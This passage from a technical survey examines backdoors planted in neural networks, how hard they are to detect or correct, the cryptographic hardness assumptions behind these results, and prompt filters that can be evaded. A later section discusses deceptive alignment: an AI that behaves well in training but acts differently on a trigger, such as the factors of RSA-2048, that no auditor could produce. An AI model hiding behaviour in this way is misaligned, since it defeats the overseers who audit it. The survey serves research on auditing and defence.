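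Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker who can make larger changes to the input can also use an error-correcting code to make the backdoor resistant to noise. Suppose the trigger consists of a hidden message and its signature, 600 bits in total, and the noise flips each bit with probability 10%. The trigger survives intact with probability below 10⁻²⁷. If the attacker stores 15 copies of each bit and the network takes a majority vote, the network recovers the whole trigger about 98% of the time. This requires 9,000 bits of the input instead of 600, but only one more layer of threshold gates. The bank therefore needs to know roughly how much of the input an attacker can change without anyone noticing.

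*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describes Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's version of randomized smoothing, which outputs the most common answer instead of an average. If 99% of all possible noisy copies of an input give the same answer, no change to the input shorter than 2.3σ can alter the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If only 60% agree, this distance falls to 0.25σ. Agreement shows only that the answer is stable, so it can still be wrong.

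### Correcting answers with random queries

If an attacker corrupts a classifier's answers everywhere near a chosen input, the classifier gives the same wrong answer on every noisy copy of that input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids this problem. The method queries the model at random inputs from the whole distribution, where an accurate model is usually right, and then uses the structure of the correct function to work out the answer for the input of interest.

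For example, suppose the correct function is x₁x₂ + 3 modulo 11, and the attacker has corrupted the model's answer at (2, 5). We choose a random direction, say (1, 3), and query the model at three points along a line from (2, 5):

| Steps from (2, 5) | Input, modulo 11 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 8) | 5 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 3 |
| 3 | (5, 3) | 7 |

Along any line, the function is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the number of steps, so three values determine it. Its value at step 0 is 3 × 5 − 3 × 3 + 7 = 13, or 2 modulo 11. This is the correct answer for (2, 5), and we found it without querying the corrupted input.

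Each of the three inputs is uniformly random on its own. If the model is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three answers are correct with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the procedure and taking the most common result makes an error unlikely. For degree d, the same argument works with d + 1 points and an error rate of at most 1/(3(d + 1)).

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require the corrected answers to be accurate and to be essentially the same whichever accurate model the company supplied. The attacker then has almost no influence over them. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a random sample, so the only security assumption concerns the data. Their definition differs from the flagging game in several ways:

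| | Flagging game | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data distribution | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input | Chance | The attacker |
| Defender's access to the model | Weights | Queries |
| Correctly labelled data | None | Needed for some methods |
| Defender's task | Tell whether this answer has changed | Give an accurate answer that the attacker can't influence |

They proved that correction works for three kinds of data:

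- If the correct labels are close to a sum of a few parities with large weights, the bank can find those parities by querying the model and re-estimate their weights from clean data. This produces a complete clean model. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions of only a few input bits.
- If the labels are close to a linear function of n real numbers, the bank can correct one answer at a time without any labelled data. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. The allowed error grows by a factor of about 20n. If the noise in the labels is benign, a better method reduces this growth to about n^0.9.
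- If the labels are close to a polynomial of degree d, a similar method works, but the error can grow by a factor of n^O(d).

These are all simple functions. A PRF has no parities with large weights, because an observer could find such parities with queries and use them to predict the function. The method for parities therefore doesn't help if the honest network computes a PRF. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has structure that would allow this kind of correction.

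### Controlling the training run

A company can't plant a backdoor in the random numbers used in training if it doesn't choose them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to ensure this. The bank could supply the numbers, the company could prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly. In a simple joint protocol, each server commits to a random string before seeing the others' strings. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them with XOR. If all of them complete the protocol, one honest server is enough to make the result random.

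This also prevents the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because the company would have no efficient way to find colliding inputs.

Honestly generated random numbers are not enough if the company can substitute different weights. The bank therefore also needs verified training, in which the company supplies a short cryptographic proof that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data with the agreed random numbers. Checking the proof is fast, but producing it takes considerably more computation than the training. If the bank's data is private, Alam and Saalmann note that the two parties could instead train the model through secure two-party computation, which keeps each side's inputs hidden from the other.

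The bank has to know which training algorithm it wants, so these methods suit a company that provides only computing power. They are much harder to apply if the bank is also paying for the company's expertise. They also don't protect against poisoned data, because running the algorithm correctly on poisoned data still produces a valid proof.

### When one side has more computing power

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study defenders who train their own models, so their results don't cover planted backdoors. A defence succeeds if it answers an attacker's inputs mostly correctly or flags them at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs. The paper proves that for any classification task that circuits somewhat smaller than √S can learn, there is an attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than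 √S, a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S, or both. If S is a trillion gates, the smaller side has far fewer than a million.

For tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, Gluch and colleagues constructed an example where extra computation after seeing the input makes a defence possible, but no fixed model with the same training budget could withstand the same attackers. Their proof for running time assumes that some computations can't be sped up by parallel processing, so it doesn't directly apply to a single pass through a fixed number of layers.

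*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, any prompt filter with substantially less computing power than the model must miss some harmful prompts. The main theorem applies poorly to constant-depth circuits because it uses time-lock puzzles, which the model can solve only through a long sequence of steps. Two variants need only one-way functions or public-key encryption and defeat every polynomial-time filter, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker by holding a secret key.

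## The hardness assumptions and how they stand

Nearly all the limits on predictors and auditors described so far depend on unproved assumptions. An unconditional proof that PRFs exist would settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes" in that time.

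### Why the results are conditional

PRFs can exist only if P does not equal NP. To see why, suppose P equals NP, and an observer has queried a sealed box on 256 inputs. The observer asks whether any 128-bit key gives all 256 answers. Anyone can check a proposed key quickly, so this question is in NP, and an efficient algorithm can answer it. If the box holds the PRF, the answer is yes. If it holds a random function, each of the 2¹²⁸ keys fits with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the answer is almost certainly no. The observer can therefore tell the PRF from a random function.

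If P equalled NP, an auditor could also find the triggers of both backdoors. Whether any input passes the signature check is an NP question about the weights, and so is whether any short vector has an inner product close to a half-integer with every first-layer weight vector.

A few results would hold even if the hardness assumptions failed. An observer limited to a billion queries would still not detect Goldwasser and colleagues' password backdoor, and Bogdanov and colleagues' planted networks would still be statistically close to networks with nothing planted in them.

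A proof that P ≠ NP would not make the other results unconditional. It would show that some instances of a problem are hard, but cryptography needs random instances to be hard even when the person generating them knows the answer. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts on open problems, and Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, wrote that none of them brought P versus NP any closer to being resolved. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, then said he was 96% confident that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open.

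### The natural proofs barrier

Razborov and Rudich showed in 1994 that PRFs also help to explain why it is so hard to prove that a function is outside TC0. They noticed that most proofs of this kind rely on a property of functions that meets three conditions:

- No function in the circuit class has the property.
- A noticeable share of all functions have it.
- An algorithm can test for it in time polynomial in the length of the function's truth table, which has 2ⁿ entries for n input bits.

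Razborov and Rudich called a circuit lower bound proof natural if it uses an easily tested property that many functions have and the circuits lack. The two-query attack on AC0 gives one such property, which is that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output at least a quarter of the time. Parity and nearly all other functions have this property, but AC0 circuits with enough input bits do not, so parity is not in AC0. For a function of 20 input bits, testing for the property takes about ten million comparisons between outputs.

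A natural proof against TC0 would break the PRFs in TC0. Suppose that breaking such a PRF with a k-bit key takes at least 2^(k^ε) steps, for some ε > 0. An observer could attack it as follows:

1. Let m = k^(ε/2), and fix all but m of the input bits.
2. Query all 2ᵐ settings of the remaining bits to get a complete truth table.
3. Test the table for the property.

The restricted function still has a constant-depth threshold circuit of size polynomial in m, so it lacks the property, which a random function often has. The attack takes 2^O(m) steps, while breaking the PRF was supposed to take 2^(m²). For m = 20, the observer would need a table of about a million entries to break a PRF that should take 2⁴⁰⁰ steps to break.

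If TC0 contains PRFs this secure, no natural proof can show that a function is outside TC0. The Naor-Reingold functions qualify if factoring or DDH is subexponentially hard. This hardness is plausible because the fastest published classical factoring algorithms take time exponential in roughly the cube root of the number's length. Quantum attacks don't remove the barrier, because the test in a natural proof is a classical algorithm.

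### Lower bounds in 2026

A proof can avoid the barrier if the property it relies on is rare or hard to test for. According to Aaronson, the proofs of VP ≠ VNP probably avoid it by diagonalisation, which constructs a function that differs from every small circuit on at least one input. But these proofs concern arithmetic circuits, not threshold circuits.

In November, an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication also provided the first lower bound for general Boolean circuits that grows faster than the input length. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed the bound after publication. It applies to element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all items in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) extended the Lean proof to ordinary two-input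 gates, showing that a circuit for n input bits needs on the order of n(log n)^η gates, for some η > 0 that nobody has calculated.

This bound replaces the earlier record of about 3.1n, but it adds little support for the claim about predictors. If η were 0.1, the factor (log n)^η would be only about 1.35 for a million input bits, whereas real models perform hundreds of millions of operations per input bit. For constant-depth threshold circuits, larger lower bounds on the number of wires were already known.

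No lower bound against TC0 appears among the 40 theoretical computer science headings in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which covers results up to 7 October. If an AI system does prove one, the effect on PRFs will depend on the method. A natural proof would break every subexponentially secure PRF in TC0, but a proof by diagonalisation might not affect PRFs.

### What depends on each assumption

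| Assumption | Results that use it | What falls if it is false | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | Naor and Reingold's second PRF; Kharitonov's limits on learning TC0 and AC0 | The proofs of both | A large quantum computer would break it; no published polynomial-time classical attack |
| DDH | Naor and Reingold's first PRF; one version of Chen and colleagues' limit on learning from queries | The security proof of the PRF | Same as factoring |
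| Ring-LWE (LWE over polynomials) | Banerjee and colleagues' PRF in TC0 | The lattice-based proof that TC0 has PRFs secure against chosen inputs | A quasi-polynomial quantum attack on some versions |
| LWE and worst-case lattice problems | Qian's weak PRF and hard-to-learn networks; the strength of Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor | Qian's limit on learning; the proof that outsiders can't match the backdoor's key holder | No better attack on unstructured lattices; new supporting results |
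| Continuous LWE | Goldwasser and colleagues' Fourier backdoor; Li, Zadik and Zampetakis's limit on learning | The proofs of both | Holds if worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
| Planted clique | Goldwasser and colleagues' ReLU backdoor | The argument that it is undetectable | No known polynomial-time attack; a quasi-polynomial one exists |
| One-way functions | The signature backdoor; every PRF | All PRFs and secure signatures | No known general attack |
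| iO | Kalavasis and colleagues' backdoor; Christiano and colleagues' attack on defenders | The proofs of both | Constructions exist, but they are impractical |

If an assumption is false, the proofs that use it fail, but their conclusions may still be true. The signature backdoor, for example, works with any secure signature scheme, so an attacker could replace a broken scheme with one that is still secure.

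Naor and Reingold's first function has less protection, at least without the final hash. In their toy example, the inputs 000, 100, 010 and 110 give the outputs 8, 18, 16 and 3. Modulo 23, these are 8, 8², 8⁵ and 8¹⁰, and the last exponent is the product of the two before it. Four queries that vary two input bits always give outputs with this pattern, so any efficient algorithm for DDH would recognise it and break the function.

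### Factoring, Diffie-Hellman and the undisclosed weaknesses

Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithms would break both Naor-Reingold functions, but nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to run them on numbers of practical size. The US standards agency NIST will deprecate encryption based on factoring and elliptic curves by 2030, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026).

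People have factored the challenge numbers RSA-260 and RSA-896 on classical computers with AI's help. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* attributes this to brute force, not to a mathematical weakness. The larger number has 896 bits, while widely used RSA keys have 2,048. By the standard estimate for the fastest published classical method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 30 billion times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one.

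These assumptions became less certain on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any affected scheme or publish their methods, and they said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

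US agencies had warned about these discoveries three days earlier. The National Security Agency called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a notice, while three agencies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

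According to the joint statement, the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Factoring and discrete logarithms are the obvious candidates for the affected problems, because the new standards replace systems based on them, but this is an inference. The Naor-Reingold functions described earlier use arithmetic modulo large numbers, so a weakness specific to elliptic curves would not affect them. A faster attack that still took more than polynomial time would require longer keys but leave the asymptotic assumption intact.

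### Structured and unstructured lattices

The joint statement also says these weaknesses are unrelated to four papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November. An internal version of Claude found the results, and Anthropic released Lean proofs with them. One paper describes a quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

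The attack exploits the structure that makes some lattice schemes efficient. Ordinary LWE in dimension n uses matrices of n² independent random numbers. Ring-LWE generates a matrix from one row by repeatedly shifting it and changing the sign of the number that wraps around. For example, the row (1, 2, 3, 4) is followed by (−4, 1, 2, 3). For n = 1,024, this replaces about a million random numbers with 1,024. Module-LWE builds a matrix from several such blocks, and the number of blocks along each side is the rank.

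CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) is a statement by a group of cryptographers who saw the results before publication. It gives the attack's running time as n^O(log n) for a fixed rank, where n is the block size and must be a power of two. The attack applies to only some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Anthropic reported no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice cryptosystem, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones.

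Of the constructions in earlier sections, Banerjee and colleagues' PRF in TC0 is the most exposed, because its security proof uses Ring-LWE. A quasi-polynomial attack rules out subexponential security against quantum computers for the versions of Ring-LWE it covers, but it doesn't refute the assumption that no polynomial-time attack exists. Banerjee and colleagues' matrix version avoids the problem by using ordinary LWE, but it doesn't appear to be in TC0. The attack doesn't affect Qian's weak PRF or the Fourier backdoor, because both rely on unstructured lattices.

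CIRG views the other findings as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. According to Information Age, Anthropic said the attack lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

### Large inputs and actual keys

The lattice attack is not useful against keys of the sizes people use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the standards use blocks of size 256, 512 or 1,024, far smaller than the sizes at which the attack would have an advantage. Ignoring constants, n^(log₂ n) is only 2⁶⁴ for n = 256. With the constants included, CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest standard keys would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

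The formula still shows how slowly security grows with n. If an attack took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps, 128-bit security would require n to be about 2,500, and 256-bit security would require 65,536, which is 26 times as large. If the best attack took exponential time, doubling n would be enough to go from 128-bit to 256-bit security.

Asymptotic hardness doesn't guarantee that a particular key is safe. Someone could factor RSA-896 without contradicting the assumption that factoring is hard, because the assumption only describes how the difficulty grows with the size of the number. An auditor examining one network needs to know how many operations the best attack on it would take, and knowing whether an attack runs in polynomial time doesn't give that number.

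### Planted clique, one-way functions and obfuscation

The planted clique assumption can hold only against polynomial-time algorithms. In a random graph with n vertices and no planted clique, the largest group of mutually connected vertices has at most about 2 log₂ n members, so an auditor can detect a larger planted group by checking every set slightly above that size. With 10,000 vertices, this means checking about 10⁸⁰ sets of 27, which is impossible in practice, but the running time grows only quasi-polynomially with n.

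The existence of one-way functions is the safest assumption in the table, because any of many unrelated problems could provide one. Even if factoring and discrete logarithms both turned out to be easy, lattice problems or ordinary hash functions might still do so.

iO depends on several assumptions at once. Jain, Lin and Sahai published the first construction from well-studied assumptions in 2021. One of these concerns a special kind of elliptic curve, and Shor's algorithm would break it. Other candidates avoid elliptic curves but rely on newer and less-tested assumptions. The results of Kalavasis and colleagues and of Christiano and colleagues are therefore less secure than those that need only one-way functions.

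### Conjectures about exact running times

Some conjectures specify how fast the best algorithm for a problem can be, and several of them failed in October 2026. Two such conjectures concern the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions. In 3-SAT, each condition involves at most three variables. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. The strong version, SETH, was that as more variables are allowed per condition, the time needed approaches that of trying all 2ⁿ settings.

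*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains how OpenAI refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm whose exponent is on the order of n log log n/√(log n). The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n, but the running time is still far more than polynomial. Anthropic published its own proof soon afterwards, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler one that followed within a month.

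CIRG mentions that the refutation led to slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices. The refutation also gives a subexponential way to invert any function in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits, because each output bit can be written as a few conditions on those inputs. Both kinds of attack still take more than polynomial time.

Two other conjectures failed by much smaller margins. The 3SUM hypothesis was that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis was that finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

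If we ignore constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm is n^0.0008 times faster than the old one, so a tenfold speedup would need a list of 10¹²⁵⁰ numbers. The ETH algorithm is similarly impractical. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

### Why predictors are more sensitive than auditors

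Small improvements in algorithms matter little to the claim that no efficient auditor exists. If an auditor could find a 128-bit key in 2^(0.9995 × 128) steps instead of 2¹²⁸, the attacker could restore the original level of security by adding one bit to the key. Someone without the key must do vastly more work than someone who has it, and the attacker can widen that gap with little extra computation.

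The claim that no predictor uses less computation than the network has no such margin when the predictor has the weights, because it depends on the exact amount of computation needed to produce the network's output. A designer could build a network that solves 3SUM in about n² steps and argue from the 3SUM hypothesis that no predictor has a smaller exponent. That argument is now invalid, and longer inputs only increase the predictor's advantage.

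A similar problem affects an argument about transformers. In 2022, Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde proved that computing self-attention takes time quadratic in the input length unless SETH is false. SETH is false, so their theorem no longer rules out a faster method. The falsity of SETH doesn't provide one, however, and Computational Complexity points out that the consequences of ETH and SETH may still be true even though the hypotheses are not.

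## From some networks to trained networks

The proofs so far concern networks that someone designed or tampered with. Applying them to the networks that people train takes an argument with four premises:

1. Some fixed-depth networks resist every efficient predictor or auditor with a given kind of access.
2. Training can produce such networks.
3. It can do so without anyone planning it.
4. Auditing a typical trained network is about as hard as auditing the worst possible one.

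The constructions in earlier sections establish premise 1, if the hardness assumptions hold. They leave the other three open.

### Training cannot find a key it does not have

Training on labelled examples is an efficient learning algorithm, so a network trained on the outputs of a PRF with a random key will do no better than chance on new inputs, although it may memorise the training examples. The same is true of reinforcement learning if the reward depends only on the function's values.

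A network that computes a particular PRF therefore almost certainly got the key from an outside source. Someone may have written it into the weights, as the company in the bank example does with its public key. The training data may also reveal it. Suppose the examples for the Naor-Reingold function include the exponent after each input bit. In the toy example with modulus 11, switching on the last bit changes the exponent from 3 to 10. Since 3 × 7 is 10 modulo 11, the last number in the key is 7. But an auditor with the same data can calculate the key in the same way.

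A language model may also have read the description of a cipher or hash function. It then doesn't have to discover the function from examples, but it still needs weights that compute it. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, applies 64 rounds in sequence, so a direct implementation in a single forward pass would need at least 64 layers. The Naor-Reingold function needs only a few layers, but they are enormous. Training on final answers gives little guidance towards either circuit, because one early mistake makes the output look unrelated to the correct one. A model can avoid the depth limit by writing out its steps, but its computation then no longer has a fixed depth.

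### Hardness that nobody planned

A network could still be hard to analyse for reasons unrelated to its labels, and random choices alone may be enough to make it so. A circuit is reversible if each gate maps different inputs to different outputs. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), researchers conjecture that random reversible circuits on n bits are pseudorandom once their depth is roughly proportional to n. These circuits are deeper than TC0 allows, but nobody has to design them.

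Shallow networks are another example, because no efficient search can find collisions in a random compressing first layer, even if nobody has planted one. Bogdanov and colleagues find this remarkable because cryptographic functions are nearly always deliberately designed. They suspect that collisions are also hard to find when the compressing matrix is not Gaussian, but they have not proved it.

However, training doesn't create this hardness, because it leaves the first layer as it was drawn. The hidden collisions also don't make the network's ordinary answers hard to predict, and they are so rare that they will almost never matter unless someone knows where they are.

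More generally, training seems unlikely to produce cryptographic functions, because it adjusts the weights to exploit regularities in the data, and a PRF has none that an efficient learner can use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that most cryptography relies on exact arithmetic in rigid algebraic structures, where a small change can destroy security. Models that learn from noisy data can't easily express such operations.

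Any behaviour a network learned from examples is learnable. If the network gives the correct label on 99% of inputs, an auditor could label new inputs with its answers and repeat the training. Only 1% of the new labels would be wrong, so the copy would probably be about as accurate. Retraining could take as much compute as the original training, and the copy might be no smaller, so this doesn't provide a low-compute predictor. But it suggests that any cryptographic hardness in a trained network would mostly affect behaviour that the data doesn't determine, such as its answers on very rare inputs.

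### When the model is the planner

Rare inputs matter in discussions of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) compares such a system to a backdoored model. The trigger is any sign that training is over, and the training process takes the role of the attacker. It is hard to decide what to assume this attacker can do, because an attacker without limits always wins and any particular limit may be unrealistic.

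According to the essay, ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated PRF, but informal obfuscation is much more plausible, because researchers still can't read most of what goes on inside trained networks. That inability is weaker evidence than a cryptographic proof, since better tools might make those networks readable.

A deceptive model could hide a backdoor without a secret key. It could behave well unless its input contained the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published challenge number of 2,048 bits. Threshold circuits can multiply in constant depth, so a shallow network could check the factors. If factoring a number of this size is infeasible, no auditor could produce the trigger. Ordinary training would neither reward nor penalize this rule, because the trigger would never appear in the data, so the rule would have to come from the model's own planning.

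Relearning works as a defence in the flagging game when backdoors are rare enough, but it may not work here. We can reasonably assume that deceptive behaviour is also rare, because training would correct it if it were common. But relearning succeeds in the game because random examples are unlikely to include a randomly chosen trigger. A deceptive model would choose its trigger by reasoning, and a copy trained in the same way might become deceptive too.

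According to the essay, there is more hope for defenders who can watch the training. A developer can record everything that happens during training, and that record might be as useful as having the attacker's key in the flagging game.

### Does every network have an explanation?

If their assumptions hold, the backdoor constructions show that no efficient auditor can check every network from its weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has a more limited goal. It hopes to find complete explanations of trained networks by using information from their training. These explanations would be meant for algorithms, and people might not be able to understand them.

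ARC starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. A trained network's low error is also far too unlikely to be a coincidence.

ARC's formal version concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random permutation would send about 1,024 of them to outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that it sends none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have this property for obvious reasons, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

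The conjecture is that a polynomial-time verifier exists with two properties:

- For every circuit with the coincidence, some explanation of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation does.

If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, meaning that "no" answers to NP questions always have short proofs too. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. The 99% version lets the verifier accept some circuits without the coincidence, so an explanation only needs to identify suspicious structure and doesn't have to be a proof. Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture yet. ARC says a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense.

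*Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, an essay by a former ARC intern, argues that any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle will almost certainly fail. Some mathematical truths have no proof in a given logical system, and encryption can make a circuit behave surprisingly for a reason nobody can guess without a secret key. The essay still calls the approach promising for realistic networks, just as logic is useful despite unprovable truths.

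The objection from cryptography casts more doubt on whether explanations can be found than on whether they exist. The network discussed earlier tests whether a pseudorandom generator maps its input to a stored string. If the designer generated that string from a secret seed, the seed is a short explanation of why the network can output 1, and anyone who has it can check it by running the generator once. But no efficient algorithm can find the seed from the weights. So the conjecture could be true even if auditors could not find the explanations they need.

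### Building the explanation during training

ARC proposes constructing the explanation alongside the network. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) states this as a conjecture about two algorithms. The training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, and the explaining algorithm turns the same seed into an explanation, taking at most a constant factor longer. An estimator then uses the explanation to calculate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation.

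The estimator must work by deduction from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe.

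Sharing the seed with the explaining algorithm avoids the problem of hidden keys. In the Fourier backdoor, the seed contains the attacker's random choices, including the key, so the algorithm can copy the key into its explanation. A company auditing its own training run has the seed, but the bank's auditor doesn't. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, accepts that obfuscation would make analysing the finished weights hopeless in the worst case. It proposes recording each new structure as training adds it.

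ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a deductive method that is substantially more efficient than sampling for wide feedforward networks with random weights. Random weights can therefore make collisions hard to find in one kind of network while leaving the average output easy to estimate in another.

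Trained networks are proving much harder, even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters and two input numbers, ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from a few calculations. The largest network that it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. A network with 432 parameters finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, but ARC can't yet explain that figure well enough to match sampling. In his August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described such models as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

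This difficulty has little to do with cryptography. Picking the second-largest number predicts the 432-parameter network's output with 95.3% accuracy and takes about a dozen comparisons, but it doesn't explain why the network makes the errors it does. A predictor can therefore be fairly accurate and take little computation without fully explaining the network.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the plan can succeed. One of his main objections, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), concerns facts that a network absorbs from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains this further. Anyone explaining the model has to accept some facts of this kind without further explanation. But if they also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, they will miss deception.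 Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which facts to accept.

In a 2026 comment on the essay, ARC's returning leader wrote that ARC now tries to explain everything in purely computational settings, such as how losing a queen affects a model's chances in a chess game against a known opponent. ARC accepts brute facts only about data from the outside world, and prefers simpler ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This is a reason to treat the two claims differently, but ARC has not tested this idea on a real model.

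ARC regards the plan as a gamble. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them for neural networks is tractable. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Certifying part of a network

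Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of networks, often try to explain one behaviour rather than the whole network. They look for a part of the network, called a circuit, that accounts for that behaviour. To test it, they hold the rest of the network at fixed values and check whether the output stays about the same.

Checking whether part of a network matches the full network on every input is intractable in the worst case, even with two layers of threshold gates. A two-layer network can compute whether an assignment satisfies a 3-SAT formula, using an OR gate for each clause and an AND gate to combine them. If we hold all the OR gates at 0, the remaining part always outputs 0, so it matches the full network on every input exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast method that always gave the right answer would therefore solve 3-SAT, which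 is NP-complete.

Even so, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified circuits in several image-recognition networks. Their method runs the full network and the candidate circuit on the same input, and a verification program proves that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other everywhere in a region around chosen images. Circuits that earlier methods found by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

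The number of checks needed to find a circuit depends on how small the circuit has to be. If no single component can be removable, the number grows with the square of the network's size, up to about a million checks for 1,000 components. If only one component has to be essential, about ten checks are enough. Each check can be slow, and neither guarantee ensures that the circuit is the smallest possible. For example, a network's output might be the XOR of several units, three of which compute x₂, x₁ and x₁. Together these three give x₂, so removing both copies of x₁ doesn't change the output, even though removing any one of the three units does.

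These results show that a problem can be intractable in general and still be solvable for some trained networks. But the same methods might not find a backdoor, because a certificate covers only the chosen region and a trigger may lie outside it.

An auditor could instead reject any network without a certificate that the whole network has no backdoor. As with certificates of robustness, however, if the backdoor is undetectable from the weights, an efficient verifier that never issues a false certificate must also reject nearly all honest networks of the same design. The rule is therefore useful only for designs in which honest networks are easy to verify, and developers would have to choose such a design before training.
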